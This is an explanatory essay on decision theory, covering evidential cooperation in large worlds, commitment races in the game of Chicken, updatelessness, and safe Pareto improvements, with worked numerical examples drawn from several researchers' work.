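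| Agent | Can keep | Or can give | Gets if all keep | Gets if all give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B | $1 | $7 |
| B | $1 | $5 to C | $1 | $4 |
| C | $2 | $7 to A | $2 | $5 |

A gives by clapping her hands, B by whirring an antenna and C by stamping a wheel. If A thinks of her choice as "clap or do nothing", its connection to C's wheel is hard to see. Chi and Aldred suggest that she think of it as "give or keep". C faces that choice too, and is related to B as A is to C. If A gives, C probably gives, and A gets $7 instead of $1.

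The link doesn't have to be perfect, but some agents need a stronger link than others. Giving costs A $1 and may bring her $7, so giving is worthwhile if it raises the chance that C gives by more than 1/7. B needs to raise the chance that A gives by more than 1/4, and C needs to raise the chance that B gives by more than 2/5. If each agent's giving raises the relevant chance by only 0.3, C should not give. A can work this out, so she has no reason to give, and then neither does B. A long chain of helpers could therefore fail because one member stands to gain too little relative to what it gives.

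The actions available to real agents on different planets will have even less in common than clapping and stamping. Chi and Aldred answer that these agents all face the same abstract decision of whether to commit to cooperating with other agents who do ECL. If you make that commitment, it is evidence that others make it too, even if it leads them to act very differently from you.

This sensibly extends the argument beyond identical situations, but it depends on the agents describing their decisions the same way. The two penny games showed that a payoff table doesn't determine which of another player's options counts as the same as yours. C might describe its choice as "give up $2 or not" and see little connection with A, who gives up only $1. Many agents are more likely to think of a simple description than a complicated one, but nobody can check which description a distant agent uses.

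### Choosing a compromise

An agent who has committed to promoting other agents' values still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperating agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights chosen so that everyone gains equally from the compromise. Agents with different utility functions would then act as if they shared one.

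*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows why all agents have to maximise the same weighted sum of their values. If two agents use different weights, each can shift some effort towards the value it is better placed to produce, and both values gain. If no such improvement is possible, the agents' choices must maximise a single weighted sum.

In one of Treutlein's examples, adapted from Armstrong, one agent has 10 units of resources and a second has 5. Each unit that anyone spends on the first agent's values produces 1 for that agent. The second agent's values have diminishing returns, so *x* units spent on them in one place produce √(2*x*). If both agents spend everything on their own values, the first gets 10 and the second gets √10, or about 3.16.

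| Each agent spends on the second's values | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 12 | 3.46 |
| 2 units | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 units | 10 | 4.47 |

Both agents do better in the first two rows than they would without cooperating, but the first agent is no better off in the last row. The first agent prefers the top row, and the second prefers a lower one. They can't negotiate, so they have to settle on the same row by reasoning alone.

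Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains. Here each agent spends about 1.85 units on the second agent's values, and the two agents get about 11.3 and 3.8. Many agents might settle on this solution independently, because it follows from a few plausible axioms. Another approach is to rescale all the utility functions to a common standard, such as equal variance, and add them up. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated, and such agents have no reason to take part.

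The bargaining solution measures each agent's gains against what it would have got without a compromise, so the agents also have to agree on that baseline. The obvious choice is the outcome if everyone pursued their own values, but in some bargaining theories the baseline depends on what each side could threaten to do. Nobody makes explicit threats in ECL, so Treutlein doubts that coercion should affect the outcome, but doesn't rule it out.

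Some of the agents might also do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this. If the agents left out go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no compromise that every possible subgroup would prefer to keep, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third.

The theory of linked choices doesn't settle any of this. Treutlein proved that if an outcome is better for everyone than acting alone, it is one of the dependency equilibria described earlier. Agents who accept ECL could therefore all behave consistently and still aim at different compromises.

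Differences in power make the problem harder. A civilisation that controls a galaxy may see little reason to accept the weights we would propose, and the agents who could help us most may be the ones who think least like us.

### Does the link reach beyond close copies?

The most serious objection comes from DiGiovanni (2025), who argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If the correlation is more than about three times as strong in the toy model, you should keep your dollar.

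In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in June 2023, Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Human reasoning is so unstable that even two versions of one person on different days might fail to meet these conditions. The same fact may lead them to different conclusions depending on their mood or who told them.

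If the link between two agents' decisions is that delicate, a stranger is unlikely to have it with you by chance. Buhler compares this to two animals that look and behave exactly alike. The usual explanation is common ancestry, because separate lines rarely evolve such a close resemblance. Likewise, an agent whose decisions match yours probably has your kind of mind, and therefore your values.

Oesterheld holds instead that agents' skill at reasoning about means tells us little about their ends, so agents with very different goals can decide in the same way. Chi and Aldred add that reasoning should converge to some extent. Good reasoners will find the correct way to reason if there is one, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend to reason in similarly effective ways.

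Disagreement among human experts is some evidence against convergence. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. But ECL doesn't require every agent to accept it, and in a large enough universe even a rare way of thinking will have many adherents with varied goals.

Buhler's point about moods also applies to your link with agents who share your values. If a difference in mood is enough to break that link, you aren't linked to most of the 10,000 agents in the toy model either, which leaves the ratio uncertain. But the point doesn't apply to exact copies in the same situation. These copies share all your values, and as the example with 100 copies showed, a small number of them can outweigh a great many weakly linked strangers.

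No source measures the ratio. Chi believes it is high enough to make ECL worthwhile, but Chi and Aldred call its size "highly contested". The toy model shows what the answer depends on, but its figures of 0.002 and 0.001 are only illustrative.

### Guessing what strangers want

Even if the link does reach agents with other values, you still have to know what those values are. Oesterheld admits that ECL doesn't seem to help anyone decide whether to vote for or against the death penalty. He thinks studying biological and cultural evolution can provide some clues about what these agents value, and he recommends acts that would suit many different values, such as promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants take up the idea, since they will be better at finding out how to help.

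Some of those descendants may be AI systems. Chi and Aldred think the main practical implication of ECL is that it may be important to build advanced AI systems that cooperate with other value systems. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Lukas Finnveden considers how we might affect whether future AI systems do ECL, and concludes that people should already care more about what other agents want for the universe as a whole.

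Buhler doubts that broad clues about other agents' values are enough. You need to know what the agents linked to you want, and they may be an unusual sample of all the agents who accept ECL. Extremely detailed simulations could perhaps tell you, but they might use more resources than you could gain. Buhler expects that people who act on rough guesses will more often give something up and get nothing in return than benefit from a trade.

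If you are bad at guessing what other agents value, agents who reason as you do are probably about as bad at it, so you can't count on benefiting from their better guesses. In the toy model, suppose that half the money agents spend on values other than their own has no effect. The help you receive from strangers then falls from $29.70 to $14.85, so spreading is worth about $15.50 and keeping is better. The break-even ratio rises to about 0.65.

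Uncertainty about who exists also reduces the gains from cooperating. In one of Treutlein's models, two kinds of agent each divide their resources between both sets of values. The gains fall roughly with the square of each kind's confidence that the other is common, so halving that confidence cuts them to about a quarter. They fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, because the first few units spent on neglected values then do a lot of good.

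### If causal decision theory is right

A causal agent has no reason to take part in ECL, because it can't affect distant agents. Committing in advance doesn't change this. Oesterheld points out that distant agents, unlike the two clones, don't come from a future version of the agent making the commitment, so its commitment can't cause them to cooperate.

He allows one exception, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, the universe keeps splitting into branches, and your present self will have successors in many of them. A commitment you make today would cause all of them to cooperate. But Chi and Aldred note that agents in closely related branches may largely share our values, which makes cooperating with them less useful.

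Treutlein cites an argument by MacAskill, Vallinder and others that even a small credence in evidential decision theory may be reason enough to take part, because far more is at stake if it is true. In the toy model, spreading costs your values 97 cents by causal standards and gains them about $9.33 by evidential standards. If you can compare the two amounts directly, spreading is worthwhile as long as you give evidential theory more than about a 9% chance of being right. With a hundred times as many agents of each kind, about 0.1% is enough.

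Many people will be uncomfortable acting on a theory they think is almost certainly false because more would be at stake if it were true. The argument also raises the stakes without showing whether you should cooperate. If your influence on strangers is less than a third of your influence on agents who share your values, then by evidential standards you just lose more by giving your dollar away in a larger universe.

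## When do early commitments make cooperation fail?

The person about to be cloned did well to fix both clones' moves before the split, because one decision applied to both. Two agents who commit separately can do much worse. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve.

| | Column goes straight | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
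| **Row goes straight** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither move dominates, because a driver should swerve if the other goes straight (a payoff of 1 rather than −9) and go straight if the other swerves (5 rather than 3).

Suppose Row throws its steering wheel out of the window and Column sees this. Column can now get 1 by swerving or −9 by going straight, so it swerves and Row gets 5. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits Schelling with showing that an agent can gain by limiting its own options, and adds that this works only if others believe the commitment. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

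Two sensible drivers can both commit and crash. Suppose Row thinks there is a probability *q* that Column has already thrown out its wheel. If Column hasn't, Row expects it to see Row's commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 5 − 14*q* to Row, while giving way is worth 1, so committing is better if *q* is below 2/7. If each driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the other has already committed, each expects 2.2 from committing, so both commit and get −9.

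Exact copies who reason evidentially avoid this. Each can infer that if it throws out its wheel, the other will too, so both swerve and get 3. The danger is greater for agents who are less alike, or who treat the other's choice as fixed.

### When the drivers want the same thing

If both drivers care only about their total payoff, a crash is worth −18 and every other outcome is worth 6, so swerving guarantees 6 whatever the other driver does. Two agents with the same utility function don't compete over how the total is divided, so neither gains by committing first.

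Early commitments can prevent such agents from acting on what they learn later. Suppose two of them, Ann and Ben, agree to meet at the library. Meeting somewhere open is worth 10 to both, meeting outside a locked building is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. On the way, Ann learns that the library is closed. If she can phone Ben, they switch to the café and get 10, but if both had bound themselves to go to the library, they would get only 2.

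If she can't phone, she may have to go to the library anyway, because Ben will be there. Suppose the probability that Ben has also heard the news is *r*, and that he would then go to the café. The café is worth 10*r* to Ann and the library 2(1 − *r*), so she should go to the café only if *r* is above 1/6.

They would still have gone to the library if both had been free to drop the plan, since neither could gain by breaking it at the other's expense. They could also have agreed on "the library, or the café if it's closed", but only if they had thought that the library might be closed.

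### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes the same danger for any agents who can bind themselves. Kokotajlo considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. These agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the others do, so each agent wants to commit before it has had time to think carefully.

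Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on the date of the commitment. Suppose Row binds itself to going straight on Monday and Column does the same on Friday. If Column still knows nothing about Row, committing earlier doesn't help Row, and they crash. Suppose instead that Row studies Column's code on Monday, works out that Column will bind itself on Friday, and decides to swerve. Column has then effectively committed first, even though it won't bind itself until Friday.

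Agents who never meet can therefore race to commit too, if they reason about each other. The two distant agents in Treutlein's example preferred different compromises, so if each expects the other to work out its policy and adapt to it, each has a reason to settle on its favourite and stop thinking. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that bluffing is useless against agents who can follow your reasoning.

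Early commitments can make cooperation fail even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Because they define bullying differently, they go to war when they meet years later.

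The two standards can lead to quite different divisions. In one example, two agents must agree on how to divide 100 units or get nothing, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for the first agent and 33 for the second. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their claims total about 117 units, which is more than the 100 available, so both get nothing.

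Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could fail to see this coming, because the race pushes them to commit while they still know too little, although all of them would gain if everyone waited. He wasn't certain that the problem is large. He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and later wrote that he was glad he'd had no way to bind himself.

### Holding firm or responding

Some people expect very capable agents to avoid these races by being updateless. In 2024, Martín Soto argued that this would not remove the underlying trade-off. If your move depends on what you learn about another agent, that agent can steer you, but if your move doesn't depend on it, you are stuck with whatever you believed when you chose your policy.

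In Chicken, a driver who plans to watch the other car and swerve if necessary will never crash, but anyone who knows the plan will go straight and leave the driver with a payoff of 1. A driver who plans to go straight regardless gets 5 against opponents who respond to the plan and −9 against those who don't. A driver choosing between these plans beforehand has to consider how many opponents of each kind to expect. If two updateless drivers both expected mostly responsive opponents, they will both go straight and crash.

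An agent doesn't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is again ignoring them. Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because the other agents would be more intelligent too. Similarly, a Go program that improves can beat humans more easily, but it has no easier time beating a copy of itself.

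Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they can learn it and still react as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but thought the problem remained, because the earlier self has to decide which facts its later actions should depend on, and it can decide badly. Agents who started with different beliefs may also adopt conflicting policies.

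Another commenter proposed that agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations, so that thinking harder would never put them at a disadvantage. Soto replied that the line between the two may not be sharp, and that other agents might not observe it.

The most practical suggestion was to make bullying unprofitable. Yudkowsky had described how this might work in a game where two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player demands $6 and you think $5 is fair, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 to them on average, so they would have done better to ask for $5.

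The same method works in Chicken if you think 3 each is fair. When the other driver has committed to going straight, you go straight with probability *x* and otherwise swerve. The other driver then expects 5 − 14*x*, which is less than 3 if *x* is above 1/7. At *x* = 0.15, the other driver expects 2.9 and you expect −0.5, while always swerving would have given you 1.

You rarely suffer that loss against drivers who can predict this policy, because they have no reason to commit. But you will still face drivers who committed because they assumed you were a different sort of agent, and drivers who sincerely think that 5 is their fair share. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution would need to do.

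### Thinking of something new

Open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent add overlooked possibilities to its prior, deals with part of the problem. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and always predicts her policy correctly. The predictor goes straight if she would respond by swerving, which gets her 1, and swerves if she would go straight regardless, which gets her 5. She therefore resolves to go straight whatever she sees.

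She then sees the predictor go straight, which she had thought impossible. It now occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are stubborn, meaning they go straight no matter what they foresee. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its policy and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability *c* it should have given to stubborn predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and which policy would then have been best.

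Always going straight was worth 5(1 − *c*) − 9*c* = 5 − 14*c*, and swerving whenever the predictor goes straight was worth 1, so Alice should revise her policy if *c* is above 2/7.

| Alice's way of deciding | After seeing the predictor go straight | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a stubborn predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-minded** | Goes straight | 5 | −9 |
| **Open-minded, *c* = 0.1** | Goes straight | 5 | −9 |
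| **Open-minded, *c* = 0.4** | Swerves | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, Alice knows she is about to crash and still goes straight, as an updateless agent would in the Bomb case.

The bottom row shows that open-mindedness can leave Alice worse off. An ordinary predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of stubborn predictors and swerve, so it goes straight and she gets 1 instead of 5. One critic complained that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in Chicken, because the other driver may take advantage of it. Kokotajlo also objected that agents would now race to make each other aware of new threats.

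The proposal's defenders replied that Alice loses nothing she should have had. If she had known about stubborn predictors from the start and put *c* at 0.4, she would have chosen to swerve, since going straight regardless was worth −0.6. They also considered having her refuse to revise her policy whenever a revision would let someone exploit her. They rejected this version, which protects the 5 but brings back the −9.

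The reply is convincing about Alice's choice, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo, because an opponent who can invent a threat she hasn't considered still has a reason to do so.

### Could very capable agents solve it?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASI) would have no need to hurry. The only important deadline is the moment an agent looks at the other's commitment. Before looking, each agent can think as long as it likes and then choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

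The post also proposes a way to keep small mistakes from turning into wars. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percent of the pie for every percent by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each. Without this extra penalty, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting one that demands only 30%, and do no worse against everyone else than if it had demanded less.

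But the losses grow quickly. If both agents follow this rule and demand *d* percent, where *d* is at least 50, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent. Each gets 35% if they both demand 55%, 20% if they both demand 60%, and nothing if they both demand two-thirds. The rule helps agents who nearly agree about what is fair, but it wouldn't have saved the two who claimed 117 units out of 100.

A day after publishing the post, the author had become less confident in the solution and gave it a 75% chance of working, since an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately and so learn about its commitment too early. Three days later, the author described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless to the agent, because it can't have encouraged those commitments. But if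 agents adopt it, committing blindly to a large demand becomes worthwhile again.

A commenter argued that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to become an agent that makes such demands. If many agents commit to never backing down in order to get a better deal, others will learn to refuse them. The author came to think this explanation might be better than the original, but also became less sure that races end fairly at all.

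### Commitments with conditions

A commitment can also depend on what the other agent commits to, as with the bank's contract for the clones and the programs that read each other's code. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), such conditional commitments can make mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional commitment by one player cannot.

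In Chicken, the players also have to agree on which deal to make. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that conditional commitments can support many outcomes. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 3 to each driver, so a driver who expects to win 5 will refuse the toss.

Agents may prefer not to see each other's commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) describes an agent that wants to use a sophisticated conditional strategy but can't yet commit to it credibly. In the meantime, the other agent might commit to a high demand, which is worth doing only if the first agent will find out and respond. The first agent can remove that incentive by making itself unable to learn what the other has committed to. If both agents do this, they may unknowingly commit to incompatible demands.

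### Making a clash cheaper

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, and someone better off, however they would have played the original. The players can accept it without agreeing on who would have won. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. In that version, an agent adopts an extra goal, such as keeping a worthless token intact, and responds to threats against the token as it would to threats against things it really values. A blackmailer can then gain as much by threatening the token, and if the threat fails, carrying it out destroys nothing of value.

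Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to a version of Chicken in which Column has a third option, "concede". Conceding gives Row 8 and Column 0, whatever Row does. Column never concedes, because swerving always gives Column more. Before playing, the drivers sign a binding agreement that each will write "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, that they will reveal the papers at the same time, and that the words will determine what they do in the game.

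| | Column writes "straight" | Column writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Row writes "straight"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Row writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If only Row writes "straight", Column concedes and Row gives Column 3 of the 8 units. If only Column writes "straight", Row gives Column 5, and if both write "swerve", Row gives Column 4. If both write "straight", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

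Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is unchanged. Each driver can expect the other to write what it would have written under the old payoffs. A driver who was sure of winning still gets 5, but if both refuse to give way, each loses 2 instead of 9.

Without the option to concede, every outcome except a crash already adds up to 6, so payments between the drivers can't improve the game in this way. Instead, the drivers can promise to avoid the crash in all cases and sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "straight". If the outsider expects each driver to write "straight" one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

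If both drivers write "straight", the outcome still has to be almost as bad for them as a crash. Suppose an agreement gave them 1 each instead of a crash. Going straight would then never give a driver less than swerving, so they might both do it every time and get 1 each, compared with about 2.67 each from randomising in the original game.

The same concern applies to programs that bargain for their owners. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study "renegotiation", in which programs replace the outcome they would have reached with one that is at least as good for both. Their definition of a safe improvement compares the same two programs with and without this change, so it leaves out the possibility that an owner who expects a clash to do less harm will choose a more demanding program.

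Players also have to agree on which improvement to adopt, since a game may have several that favour different players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements available much more often but tended to make them harder to agree on. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), looked at promises that players can check by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain move.

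*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule out such agreements. In the game of Chicken, for example, the drivers have to sign an agreement before either throws out the steering wheel. Agents in distant galaxies can't exchange written agreements at all.
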